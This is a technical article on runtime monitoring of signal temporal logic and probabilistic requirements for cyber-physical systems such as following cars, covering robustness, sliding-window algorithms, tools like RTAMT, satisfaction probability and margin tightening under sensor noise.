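# Runtime monitoring of probabilistic signal temporal logic requirements

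## Requirements on trajectories, and what a runtime monitor computes

Runtime monitoring, or runtime verification, means checking a system's behaviour against a precisely stated requirement while the system operates. The system can be a car, a drone, an insulin pump or a chemical plant. The monitor is a program that reads the system's sensor values and returns a verdict or a number, which a human operator or an automatic controller can act on. Engineers write the requirement in a formal language because a program cannot check "keep a safe distance" until someone specifies the distance in metres and how long it must be kept.

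Often the requirement also contains a probability. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, introduce a monitoring tool with an example of this kind: the probability of keeping a safe distance over the next ten seconds must be at least 0.99. As a formula:

P≥0.99 [ G[0,10] (d ≥ d_min) ]

In the formula P≥0.99(G[0,10](d ≥ d_min)), d is the distance to the vehicle ahead, which changes over time, and d_min is the smallest safe distance, a constant such as 10 metres. At any moment, the inequality d ≥ d_min is either true or false. G, short for "globally", means "always", and [0,10] restricts it to the ten seconds that start now. G[0,10](d ≥ d_min) therefore describes a single course of events, in which the distance stays safe for those ten seconds. P≥0.99 applies to all possible courses of events and requires the probability that the distance stays safe throughout to be at least 0.99.

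### Signal temporal logic

The part inside the outer brackets is written in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements on signals. A signal, or trajectory, is one or more real-valued quantities tracked over time. The simplest STL formulas are inequalities such as d ≥ 10. "Not", "and" and "or" combine formulas in the usual way, and three more operators refer to time. Below, φ and ψ are any formulas, and a and b are times in seconds from now.

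- **Always**, G[a,b] φ, is true if φ holds at every moment between a and b.
- **Eventually**, F[a,b] φ, is true if φ holds at one moment or more between a and b.
- **Until**, φ U[a,b] ψ, is true if ψ holds at some moment between a and b, and φ holds at every moment before that one.

Because φ can itself contain temporal operators, short formulas can express fairly complex requirements. For example, G[0,60] (d < 10 → F[0,3] (d ≥ 10)) requires that whenever the gap falls below 10 metres during the next minute, it recovers within three seconds. "Until" is the only temporal operator strictly needed, because "eventually φ" is the same as "true until φ", and "always φ" is the same as "not eventually not φ". Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018) point out in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* that definitions of "until" vary in small ways, such as whether φ must still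 hold at the instant when ψ begins.

### Robustness

A true-or-false verdict treats a gap of 10.1 metres and a gap of 40 metres alike. Robustness, a signed number usually written ρ, keeps the difference. It follows from the structure of the formula:

- for d ≥ c, robustness is d − c;
- for "not φ", it is the robustness of φ with the sign reversed;
- for "φ and ψ" it is the smaller of the two values, and for "φ or ψ" the larger;
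- for "always φ" it is the smallest robustness of φ within the window, and for "eventually φ" the largest;
- for "φ until ψ", take each moment at which ψ might occur and note the smaller of two numbers, the robustness of ψ at that moment and the lowest robustness of φ before it. The largest number noted is the robustness of the whole.

Suppose a car records the distance to the vehicle ahead every two and a half seconds, and the safe distance is 10 metres.

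| Time (s) | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d (m) | 16 | 13 | 10.5 | 12 | 15 |
| d − 10 (m) | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |

The robustness of G[0,10] (d ≥ 10) is the smallest entry in the bottom row, so the signal satisfies the formula with 0.5 metres to spare. For F[0,10] (d ≥ 14), the margins are 2, −1, −3.5, −2 and 1, and the robustness is the largest, 2 metres. An "until" formula could require the gap to stay at 10 metres or more until it has opened to 14 metres, between 5 and 10 seconds from now. The candidate times of 5 and 7.5 seconds give −3.5 and −2 because the gap is still below 14 metres. At 10 seconds, the margin for d ≥ 14 is 1 and the smallest earlier margin for d ≥ 10 is 0.5, so this candidate gives the smaller of the two, 0.5. The robustness is the largest of the three candidate values, 0.5 metres.

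Bartocci and colleagues state two properties that make robustness useful. If it is not zero, its sign gives the verdict. Any other signal that differs from the recorded one by less than the robustness value at every moment gets the same verdict. So if the car's radar error is always less than half a metre, the true distances at those five moments also satisfied the requirement. When robustness is zero, its sign doesn't determine the verdict. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (Renganathan, 2026) gives the example of a value of 5 and the requirement x ≥ 5. The requirement holds and its negation fails, but both have robustness zero.

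The number depends only on the worst moment, a weakness that Maler singles out in *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification*. A car that stayed at 10.5 metres for the full ten seconds would score the same 0.5 as the car in the table, which came that close once. The number also ignores anything that happens between samples. The gap could have dropped to 9 metres between the samples at 5 and 7.5 seconds, and the result would still be 0.5.

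### One behaviour, seen as it unfolds

Verification before deployment checks whether every behaviour the system could produce satisfies the requirement, which takes a mathematical model of the system. Monitoring, in Maler's comparison, checks whether one given behaviour belongs to the acceptable set, so the system can remain a black box. This is a far easier problem, although the verdict covers only that one behaviour. Bartocci and colleagues note that no algorithm can settle the general verification question for STL, even for simple classes of systems, whereas the time needed to check one recorded signal grows linearly with its length.

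A monitor working from a recording has all five distances from the start, but on the road they arrive one at a time. Five seconds in, the monitor has 16, 13 and 10.5, and half the window lies ahead. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) calls any full signal that begins with the part already observed a "completion". Some completions of these three samples keep the gap above 10 metres and others do not, so neither "true" nor "false" is justified yet. A verdict is final only when it holds for every completion. One sample of 9 metres would make the "always" requirement permanently false, but nothing can make it true before the tenth second. An "eventually" requirement becomes true as soon as one sample meets the condition, and can be settled as false only at the end of the window.

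Many monitors therefore have a third verdict, "unknown". Others return the range in which the final robustness must lie. After five seconds, that range is −10 (if the gap closes completely) to 0.5. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a monitor that postpones each evaluation until the formula's whole look-ahead has passed. This takes ten seconds for the safe-distance requirement and 63 seconds for the recovery requirement above. By then the collision may already have happened, so to warn the driver in time, a monitor needs some account of how the signal is likely to continue.

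### Satisfaction probability

That account is usually a stochastic system, whose future is described by a probability distribution over trajectories. When the formula is evaluated on a trajectory drawn from this distribution, the verdict is a random variable with two values, and robustness is a real-valued random variable, as *Data-Driven Verification under Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) puts it. The satisfaction probability is the probability that the drawn trajectory satisfies the formula. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) uses the same definition. The requirement P≥0.99 [ φ ] holds if this probability is at least 0.99. *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017) expresses such a condition in terms of robustness as Pr[ρ > 0] ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is 0.01 for this requirement.

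If the car has 200 equally likely futures and the gap falls below 10 metres in three of them, the satisfaction probability is 197/200, or 0.985, and the requirement fails. It fails even if the future a monitor would pick as its single best guess has comfortably positive robustness.

Averaging robustness over the futures does not fix this, because the average does not reliably indicate the probability of satisfaction. *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) reports a simulated model that satisfied a formula with probability 0.4552, even though the formula's average robustness was −53.15. Robustness averaged 169.89 over the trajectories that satisfied the formula and −239.52 over the rest. The paper also warns that a high average can occur with a small probability of satisfaction.

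Probability is also harder to compute than robustness. The robustness of a long formula can be computed from the robustness of its parts by taking minima and maxima. Satisfaction probability cannot in general be computed from the probabilities of the parts, because the parts may depend on each other. Yoo and Belta (2015), in *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, multiply the parts' probabilities anyway. In their worked example, a drone has probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 of detecting a target at five successive steps, and it must make a detection both within steps 0 to 3 and within steps 1 to 4. The probabilities for the two windows are 0.988 and 0.976, and their product is 0.964. But the windows share three steps, so the product is wrong even if the five steps are independent of one another, in which case the correct probability is 0.969. The product here is only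 slightly too low, which is cautious, but multiplication can also give a result that is far too high. For the contradiction "φ and not φ", where φ has probability 0.5, it gives 0.25, although the true probability is zero.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

A distribution over the car's trajectories has to account for at least measurement noise and the randomness of what happens next. When the radar reads 10.5 metres, the true gap may be 10.1 or 10.9. Quansah and Bonnah estimate this error by fitting a distribution to the differences or ratios between paired true values and sensor readings in calibration data. A better sensor reduces the error, but even if the monitor had the exact gap, the driver ahead might brake in two seconds or not at all. Together, these two sources of uncertainty give the monitor's predictive distribution, its probabilities for present and future states given the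 data so far.

The third source of uncertainty is ignorance of the right model. An engineer may have fitted the radar's error in dry weather and deployed the car in rain, or underestimated how often drivers brake hard. The monitor then computes, say, 0.995 when the true figure is 0.97, and the mistake can't be detected from the calculation. The distribution itself can account for part of this ignorance. In *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, Sadigh and Kapoor (2015) object that earlier control methods placed uncertainty only in the system's dynamics and neglected sensors and classifiers. They treat unknown parameters as random and update them as data arrive. This helps if the parameters are wrong, but not if the assumed family of models is wrong, and Maler thinks that outside software and digital hardware, models are never more than useful approximations.

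### The probability in the requirement and the confidence in the answer

Few monitors can calculate a satisfaction probability exactly. Many draw sample trajectories from the predictive distribution, count how many satisfy the formula, and put an interval around the resulting fraction. The interval has a confidence level, which is easily confused with the probability in the requirement. The 0.99 in the safe-distance requirement is the probability with which the car must meet it, whereas a 95% confidence level means that if the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true satisfaction probability. Quansah and Bonnah tested their intervals on artificial models with known satisfaction probabilities and found that about 95% of the intervals contained them.

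Whether samples are enough to show that a requirement is met depends on the sample size and the confidence level as well as the estimated probability. Suppose the requirement is that a car keeps a safe distance with probability at least 0.99, and 995 of 1,000 sampled trajectories do so. The estimate is 0.995, but the 95% interval, by the Wilson formula that Quansah and Bonnah use, runs from 0.988 to 0.998, so a true value below 0.99 remains plausible. With 1,990 out of 2,000, the estimate is the same and the lower end rises to 0.991, just enough to meet the requirement. At 99% confidence, the lower end for the same 2,000 samples falls to 0.989. The car and the requirement are the same in all three calculations. A higher confidence level does not protect against a wrong model, because the samples come from that model.

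The literature uses the word "confidence" inconsistently. Sadigh and Kapoor write that a signal satisfies a condition "with confidence" 1 − ε, where 1 − ε is the probability threshold in the requirement. In *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, which uses an older relative of STL, Fischer (2025) pairs each probabilistic prediction with a confidence score that eventually grows without bound, so the score cannot be a probability.

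### Origins

Maler's group in Grenoble introduced STL in 2004, initially for analog and mixed-signal circuits. Fainekos and Pappas developed robustness for a closely related logic in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009), and Donzé and Maler developed it for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010). Two versions of probabilistic signal temporal logic (PrSTL), which is STL with probability thresholds, appeared within weeks of each other in 2015. Yoo and Belta submitted theirs at the end of September and wrote that they knew of no earlier one. Sadigh and Kapoor posted theirs in October and published it in 2016, with the threshold attached to each inequality instead of the whole formula. Both papers are about choosing control inputs, and monitoring was slow to follow. In 2026, Quansah and Bonnah wrote that PrSTL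 still had no practical runtime tool, while established monitors such as RTAMT and Breach computed the robustness of one signal at a time.

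## A robustness monitor for a following car

A car follows another along a motorway, and its radar measures the gap d once a second. The gap must always be at least 5 metres, written G (d ≥ 5), with no time limit and no probability. RTAMT, the Real-Time Analog Monitoring Tool, computes the robustness of such formulas during the drive. It is a Python library from Toyota's North American research arm and the Austrian Institute of Technology, and part of it also has a faster C++ version. When Ničković and Yamaguchi (2020) introduced RTAMT, tools such as Breach and S-TaLiRo already computed robustness from recordings, but the two researchers knew of no other tool that computed it online, for both future and past formulas, within the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used software framework for robots.

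The user declares the variables, writes the formula as a line of text and passes each new reading to an update function, which returns the robustness as a number.

### From "always" to "so far"

No monitor can compute the final robustness of G (d ≥ 5) while the drive continues, because the next reading could always be lower. When run online, RTAMT accepts future operators only if they have a time limit. Requirements can instead use past operators. "Historically", H[a,b] φ, means that φ held at every moment between a and b seconds ago. "Once", O[a,b] φ, means that φ held at at least one of those moments, and "since" is the past counterpart of "until". These formulas depend only on readings the monitor already has, so it can return their robustness immediately.

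With no time limit, the robustness of H (d ≥ 5) is the smallest margin since the start of the drive, so the monitor has to store only that number. But a single reading of 4.5 metres would keep the output at −0.5 or lower for the rest of the drive. The windowed version, H[0,w] (d ≥ 5), covers only the last w seconds, so a bad reading stops affecting the output once it is more than w seconds old.

### The monotonic deque

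A simple way to compute a windowed minimum is to store every reading in the window and search them all at each update. With 100 readings a second and a ten-second window, that takes about 1,000 comparisons per reading. Lemire's *Streaming Maximum-Minimum Filter Using No More than Three Comparisons per Element* describes a faster method, which lets the monitor discard a reading as soon as an equal or smaller one arrives. The older reading can never again be the minimum, because the newer one will stay in the window longer.

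The remaining candidates go into a deque, or double-ended queue, a list that a program can shorten at either end. They stand in order of arrival and their margins rise from front to back, which is why the deque is called monotonic. For each new reading, the monitor

1. drops the front entry if it is more than w seconds old;
2. drops entries from the back for as long as their margins are equal to or greater than the new one;
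3. adds the new margin at the back, with its time;
4. returns the margin at the front.

Here are eight readings with a window of two seconds, which holds three readings.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Margin d − 5 | Dropped from front | Dropped from back | Deque, front to back | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 4 | | | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 11 | 6 | | | 4, 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 7 | | | 4, 6, 7 | 4 |
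| 3 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 7, 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 | | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | | | −0.5, 2 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 3 | | | −0.5, 2, 3 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 9 | 4 | −0.5 | | 2, 3, 4 | 2 |

At 3 seconds, the oldest margin expires. The monitor also removes 7 and 6, which are still inside the window but can no longer be its minimum because the new margin, 5, is smaller. The violation at 4 seconds stays at the front until it is more than two seconds old, and then the next candidate, 2, takes its place without a search.

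Each reading enters the deque once and leaves it at most once. Each comparison at the back either removes an entry or ends the search for that reading, so n readings need at most 2n comparisons, however long the window is. The run above takes eight. Although the average is at most two comparisons per reading, a single reading can need many more. If the gap widened steadily for 1,000 readings and then collapsed, the one low reading could remove as many as 1,000 entries, and an engineer with a strict deadline for every update has to allow for that. Lemire's full algorithm tracks both the maximum and the minimum and never needs more than three comparisons per reading on average, whereas a direct search of w readings takes 2w − 2.

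RTAMT has a dense-time monitor and a discrete-time monitor. The dense-time monitor accepts readings at any moment and assumes that the signal keeps its last value between them. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe a sliding-window algorithm of this type as its key ingredient. The discrete-time monitor expects evenly spaced readings. Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026), who present a competing Rust library in *MSTLO*, found that RTAMT's discrete-time monitor does not use the deque, so the computation per reading grows with the window.

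The user has to check the assumption that readings are evenly spaced. RTAMT's default sampling period is one second, with a tolerance of 10%. If a radar message arrives 1.12 seconds after the previous one, RTAMT adds one to a counter of sampling violations, which the user's program can read.

### Windows that are still open

Some requirements refer to future values. RTAMT postpones their evaluation by translating the future formula into a past one, a step called pastification. For example, the recovery rule d < 10 → F[0,3] (d ≥ 10) becomes O[3,3] (d < 10) → O[0,3] (d ≥ 10), which means that if the gap was below 10 metres exactly three seconds ago, it has been 10 metres or more at some point since. For a plain "always", the translation only changes the time each output value is assigned to. The robustness of G[0,2] (d ≥ 5) for the window that opens at 4 seconds is the value in the table at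 6 seconds.

If a monitor re-evaluates such a rule at every reading, the wait does not delay the first alarm. The 4.5-metre reading is the last one in the window that opened at 2 seconds, so the output turns negative as soon as the reading arrives. Delay becomes a problem when one formula combines different look-aheads. If the engineer adds "and the gap reaches 20 metres at least once in the next 30 seconds", RTAMT evaluates both parts after 30 seconds, so the 4.5-metre reading first affects the output 28 seconds late. Monitoring the two parts as separate formulas avoids this delay.

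Deshmukh and colleagues compute the range of robustness values that are still possible. Each inequality at a future moment gets the widest interval the signal allows. If the radar can report gaps from 0 to 200 metres, the margin at an unseen moment lies between −5 and 195. The usual rules then apply to both ends of the intervals: the minimum of two intervals runs from the smaller of the lower ends to the smaller of the upper ends. For the two-second window that opens at 3 seconds, the monitor returns

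- −5 to 5 after the first reading;
- −5 to −0.5 after the second;
- exactly −0.5 after the third.

After the second reading, the upper end is negative, so the monitor can report the violation a second before the window closes. For the window that opens at 5 seconds, the lower end stays at −5 until the last reading arrives, because the method does not rule out the gap falling to zero in the next second.

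The intervals were designed mainly to save simulation time. Deshmukh and colleagues tested them on a model of a diesel engine's air system that takes five seconds to simulate each second of operation. For one requirement, the monitor stopped 801 of 1,000 simulations early and cut the total from 33.4 hours to 26.2. With settings that never allowed an early stop, the monitor added less than 0.2% to the running time.

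That overhead is small compared with the time a slow simulation takes, but a monitor in a car doesn't run alongside a simulation. Thomsen and colleagues directly measured the overhead per reading on a laptop. Their nested formula requires that whenever a signal rises above one level during a 1,000-second window, it falls below another within 100 seconds. The "until" formula also spans 1,000 seconds, and readings come once a second.

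| Monitor | Output | Nested formula (µs per reading) | "Until" formula (µs per reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTLO | true or false, as early as possible | 0.27 | 1.1 |
| MSTLO | robustness, after waiting | 0.29 | 4.4 |
| MSTLO | interval of robustness | 469 | 2,730 |
| RTAMT, discrete-time | robustness, after waiting | 4.8 | 218 |
| RTAMT, dense-time | robustness, after waiting | 77 | not supported |

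Intervals take hundreds of times longer to process because they often overlap. When two intervals overlap, neither may be clearly lower, so the deque can discard far fewer entries. A 1,000-second window at one reading a second holds about as many readings as a ten-second window at 100 a second, which is closer to what a car would need. In that setting, the slowest entry in the table would take 2.7 of the 10 milliseconds between readings. For a rule like the five-metre gap, an early true-or-false verdict gives the same warning with a tiny fraction of the computation. The developers of one of the two tools made the comparison between them, and they attribute part of RTAMT's slowness to its heavier use of Python.

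### RTAMT in use

Yamaguchi and colleagues timed RTAMT on a desktop computer, using an "always" formula with windows of 100 to a million time units. The C++ version was roughly ten times faster than the Python version. The slowest combination, dense time in Python, took about half a millisecond per reading, a twentieth of the 10 milliseconds available at 100 readings a second.

They also applied it to a simulation of Toyota's Human Support Robot, a wheeled household robot with one arm. One formula required the robot to stay more than 0.3 metres from every obstacle for three seconds. Three others required perception to estimate positions accurately, the planner to choose paths clear of obstacles, and the controller to follow the path. The researchers then deliberately gave the planner wrong waypoints, and the robot ran into a desk. The robustness of the planner's formula became negative before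 that of the distance formula, while the perception and control formulas stayed positive, which indicated that the planner was at fault. The distance and perception formulas used the robot's true position, which a simulator supplies but a real robot does not have.

The second application was a model of an aircraft's elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch. The requirement was that they follow the pilot's commands closely and promptly enough. RTAMT scored 16 simulations with different command sizes and frequencies, showing which commands brought the system closest to failure. An optimiser then searched for commands that lowered the robustness further until the requirement failed. A true-or-false verdict could not have guided that search. Both applications were simulations, and Yamaguchi and colleagues list physical tests as future work.

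### Adding a model of the car

An interval that allows the gap to drop to zero within a second includes physically impossible futures. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (Han, Li and Yin, 2025) uses a model of the system to rule these out. Its monitor reports "violated" if no sequence of control inputs can still satisfy the formula, and "feasible" if at least one can. One example is a vehicle that approaches an obstacle too fast to stop.

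An example shows the difference from robustness. Suppose a car is travelling at 21 metres per second, 30 metres behind a stationary vehicle, and can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared. It needs 21²/(2 × 8), or about 27.6 metres, to stop, which would leave a gap of 2.4 metres. If it can't steer around the vehicle, it can no longer meet the five-metre requirement, although the current margin is 25 metres. At 20 metres per second, it needs exactly 25 metres to stop, so it can still comply.

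Most of the computation happens before the drive. The method works backwards from the end of the requirement's time span, finding at each step the states from which some control input leads to an acceptable state at the next step. During the drive, the monitor only checks whether the current state belongs to the stored set. Nested formulas complicate this, because whether a state is acceptable also depends on which inner conditions have already been met, and when. Han and colleagues therefore keep a record for each inner condition, marking it "satisfied", "violated" or "unknown" at every time step, and compute a separate set of states for each possible record. The number of records can double with every step, and they acknowledge that the computation remains hard for strongly nonlinear systems and long time spans.

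In one test, a building's temperature had to return to between 20 and 25 degrees within five minutes after every moment in a ten-minute period. Two temperature curves were identical until minute 13, when one left the stored set and the monitor raised an alarm, two minutes before the final deadline.

Han and colleagues prove that their monitor gives no false alarms and misses no violation that has become inevitable. The proof assumes that the current state and the control input fully determine the next state. On a motorway, the gap also depends on the driver ahead, whose braking the following car does not control. "Feasible" is also a weak assurance, because the car at 20 metres per second complies only if it brakes fully at once, and the verdict does not indicate whether it will.

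### Requirements that STL cannot express

STL compares signals with limits fixed in advance. A good cruise control should also settle: after a disturbance, the gap should become steady at some distance, and which distance may depend on the speed. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, monitor a richer language that can state this, because its formulas can say "there is a value r such that". With t as the time of the disturbance, the requirement could be

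∃r ∃c ∈ [0,10] ∀e ∈ [0,8]: |d(t + c + e) − r| ≤ 0.5

The requirement is that within ten seconds the gap comes within half a metre of some distance r and stays there for eight seconds. Each eight-second stretch that begins within those ten seconds has a range, which is the difference between its largest and smallest gap. The robustness is 0.5 minus half the smallest range. In one of the paper's examples, the smallest range is 1.25, so the robustness is −0.125.

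The monitor again waits until the look-ahead, here 18 seconds, has passed, and then computes with sets of linear inequalities instead of single numbers. On a simulated delivery drone, monitoring three requirements together took 0.021 seconds per new piece of signal, well within the drone's control interval of 0.1 seconds. On a simulated F-16 fighter jet, monitoring a rule about recovering altitude took 0.21 seconds, while new readings arrived every 0.033 seconds. Chalupa and colleagues consider this too slow for control but fast enough for warnings. That seems generous for continuous use, because a 33-second flight would take about three and a half minutes to process, and the warnings would be increasingly delayed.

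### The case for a deterministic monitor

The simple windowed minimum has strong advantages for the five-metre rule. It needs no model of how drivers behave or how radar errors are distributed, so mistakes in such a model can't affect its result. It also needs so little computation that a car could monitor hundreds of similar rules at once.

An investigator with the log and the formula can recompute every output and use the time stored at the front of the deque to find the reading that produced it. For instance, the −0.5 at 6 seconds comes from the reading at 4 seconds. Separate programs should agree exactly, and when Quansah and Bonnah ran five formulas over 100,000 samples, their tool and RTAMT returned identical robustness values. By contrast, two teams that estimate a probability from the same log can get different answers because they chose different models.

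The robustness of a longer formula is harder to interpret. Consider the rule that whenever the car ahead brakes at 3 metres per second squared or more, the gap must reach 20 metres within five seconds. If the car ahead never brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared, the robustness is at least 1, even though the following car's response was never tested. RTAMT can reveal such cases if the user marks which signals are inputs and which are outputs. The robustness may also be a margin in either metres or metres per second squared. Chalupa and colleagues point out that such a value has no direct physical meaning and suggest scaling the signals to a common range first.

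A deterministic monitor can deal with sensor error if the error has a known limit. If the error is never more than half a metre, the engineer can monitor d ≥ 5.5 instead of d ≥ 5, whatever the distribution of the errors. For a sensor whose errors are usually small but occasionally large, no useful limit exists, and robustness alone does not give the probability that the true gap was safe.

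## The same safety margin under two levels of sensor noise

The monitor in the following car estimates that the gap d is 7 metres. The limit is 5 metres, so the robustness of d ≥ 5 is 2 metres in both dry weather and heavy rain, but the probability that the true gap is at least 5 metres depends on the weather. Suppose that, given the data so far, the true gap has a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 7 metres. In dry weather, the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, so the limit is four standard deviations below the mean and the probability is about 0.99997. In heavy rain, the standard deviation is 2 metres, so the limit is only one standard deviation below the mean and the probability is about 0.84. If the requirement is a probability of at least 0.99, the car meets it in dry weather but not in heavy rain.

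For an estimate m, a limit c and a standard deviation σ, the calculation is

P(d ≥ c) = Φ((m − c) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a Gaussian distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. Robustness is m − c. The probability depends on m − c divided by σ, so a smaller margin can carry a higher probability if the sensor is precise enough.

| Estimated gap (m) | Robustness (m) | Standard deviation (m) | Probability that the true gap is at least 5 m |
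|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.99997 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9996 |

Changing the robustness cut-off would not help, because any cut-off that accepts the 6-metre estimate, with its margin of 1 metre, also accepts the 7-metre estimate in rain. In *Risk Mitigation for Interval Signal Temporal Logic Monitoring and Synthesis*, Baird, Schoer and colleagues (2025) make the same observation about such monitors in general. They note that a precise measurement may make a small margin enough, but that even a large margin does not guarantee success if the measurement is wrong.

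### What a single run can settle

The example concerns a single moment. Over a ten-second window, a probability threshold is a requirement on a distribution over trajectories, but a monitor observes only one trajectory. In *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2020) call the question of whether a stochastic system satisfies an STL formula ill-posed. Each trajectory either satisfies the formula or does not, so the system has only a probability of satisfying it.

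A car that keeps a safe distance with probability 0.99 still fails on one drive in a hundred, so one violation is compatible with the requirement. A car with a probability of 0.5 is 50 times as likely to have a violation on a given drive, but only about half as likely to have a clean drive. One violation is therefore a good reason to suspect that something is badly wrong, but it hardly helps to distinguish a probability of 0.99 from 0.98.

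With some knowledge of the system, a monitor can conclude more from one run. Fischer assumes that the system is a Markov chain with finitely many states, which means that the next state depends only on the current one. Fischer also assumes a known lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. The monitor needs no other information about the chain, not even its size. It constructs the chain most likely to have produced the run so far. This chain contains only the observed states and transitions. Fischer proves that in this chain the rest of the run satisfies the formula with probability 0 or 1, and the monitor reports "false" for 0 and "true" for 1. Its confidence score is a lower bound on the likelihood ratio between this chain and the best-fitting chain that would give the opposite verdict.

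Suppose a machine has stayed in a safe state for 50 steps and every transition has a probability of at least 0.1. If there were a way out of that state, the chance of staying there for 50 steps would be at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. The observed run is therefore at least 194 times as likely if there is no way out. After 100 steps, this lower bound rises to nearly 38,000.

That verdict is about the run under observation. The example chain in Fischer's paper has two groups of states that a run can never leave, one where the formula holds and one where it fails. The longer a run lasts, the clearer it becomes which group it has entered. But the probability of entering the group where the formula holds depends on branches that the run passed only a few times, perhaps once, so even an endless run would reveal little about it. Fischer also avoids reporting the probability that the formula holds,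 because that would require a probability distribution over possible chains, and engineers design systems instead of drawing them at random. To check a threshold, a monitor needs the transition probabilities. It can then take the current state from the run and use the model to calculate the probability of what follows.

### Average robustness and satisfaction probability

If a model is available, one could simulate many trajectories and average their robustness, which keeps the familiar units. *System Design of Stochastic Models using Robustness of Temporal Properties* (Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2016) compared this average with the satisfaction probability in models from biology. One was the Schlögl system, a set of four chemical reactions in which the number of molecules settles at either a high or a low level. The formula required the number to reach 300 within 10 time units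 and then stay at or above 300 for 15 more.

The researchers replaced the limit of 300 with values between 50 and 600 and ran 10,000 simulations for each. The correlation between average robustness and satisfaction probability was 0.84, and the points followed an S-shaped curve. The correlation was 0.97 when they varied the rate of one reaction instead, and 0.98 in a model of a single-celled alga's daily clock, where they varied a time limit in the formula. An engineer comparing settings of one system can therefore use average robustness as a rough guide to which setting is more likely to satisfy the formula. The paper uses it this way to choose model parameters.

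It is not a test of a threshold, though. If p is the satisfaction probability,

average robustness = p × (average when satisfied) + (1 − p) × (average when violated)

For the Schlögl system with the original limit, the average robustness is about −53 and the satisfaction probability is about 0.46. Another system could have the same average robustness but a satisfaction probability of 0.9, if its robustness averaged 10 over runs that satisfied the requirement and −620 over runs that violated it. A high correlation between average robustness and satisfaction probability across settings of one model doesn't rule this out, because the averages for satisfying and violating runs can both differ between systems.

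### The reply: tighten the requirement

A defender of deterministic monitors can answer that the car was checking the wrong inequality. If the engineer knows how large the random error is, they can include an allowance for it in the limit, and a deterministic monitor can check the adjusted limit.

For one moment and Gaussian error, this works perfectly. The requirement is Φ((m − 5)/σ) ≥ 0.99. Since Φ increases with its argument and reaches 0.99 at about 2.33, the requirement is equivalent to

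m ≥ 5 + 2.33σ

The monitor should check that the estimated gap is at least 6.16 metres in dry weather, 9.65 metres in rain, and 5.70 metres with the precise sensor in the last row of the table. All three verdicts are now correct. The estimate of 7 metres passes in dry weather and fails in rain, and the estimate of 6 metres passes with the precise sensor.

A window of ten readings needs a wider margin because any of the ten errors could exceed it. By the union bound, the probability that at least one does is at most the sum of the ten separate probabilities, even if the errors depend on each other. To keep the total at 0.01, the engineer can allow 0.001 for each reading, which requires a margin of 3.09 standard deviations, or 1.55 metres in dry weather. If the estimated gap is at least 6.55 metres at all ten readings, the true gap was at least 5 metres at all ten with probability 0.99 or more.

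Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend this reasoning to all STL formulas with a finite time span and call it "STL erosion". A related method in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) covers the simpler requirement of staying in a safe region. STL erosion has four steps:

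1. Pair the random system with a noise-free copy that has the same starting state and the same non-random disturbances.
2. Find a radius r such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the random trajectory stays within r of the noise-free one at every time step.
3. Tighten every inequality in the formula by r. Goal areas shrink by r on all sides and obstacles grow by r.
4. Check the tightened formula on the noise-free system with any deterministic method.

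The theorem is that if the noise-free system satisfies the tightened formula, the random system satisfies the original formula with probability at least 1 − δ.

To see why, suppose that the random trajectory stays within r of the noise-free one. Whenever the noise-free trajectory satisfies a tightened inequality, the random trajectory satisfies the original inequality at the same moment. The logical operators preserve this relation. For example, if the noise-free trajectory satisfies an "eventually" requirement because the tightened inequality holds at the fourth second, the random trajectory satisfies the original requirement because the original inequality holds at that second too. "And", "or", "always" and "until" work similarly. "Not" would reverse the relation, because tightening d ≥ 5 loosens its negation, so the method first removes every "not", for instance by writing "not (d ≥ 5)"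 as d < 5. Only the assumption that the random trajectory stays within r is probabilistic. It fails with probability at most δ, so the conclusion also fails with probability at most δ.

This part of the proof holds whatever causes the two trajectories to deviate. One can be a monitor's estimate and the other the true trajectory, so a deterministic monitor can use the result during operation.

### Assumptions and experiments

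The radius at step t comes from a formula,

r = √( Ψₜ (ε₁n + ε₂ log(T/δ)) )

where n is the number of state variables, T the number of time steps, and ε₁ and ε₂ are constants. Ψₜ measures how much noise has accumulated by step t. The formula rests on two assumptions:

- One time step multiplies the distance between two states by at most a known factor L (the Lipschitz condition).
- The noise is sub-Gaussian, which means that it averages zero and that large values are no more likely than under a Gaussian distribution of known size.

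Because of the logarithm, very high probabilities require little extra margin. Over 100 steps, moving from 0.99 to 0.9999 widens the radius by at most 22%. The factor L affects the radius far more. If L is below 1, old deviations fade and the radius levels off, but if L is above 1, the radius can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

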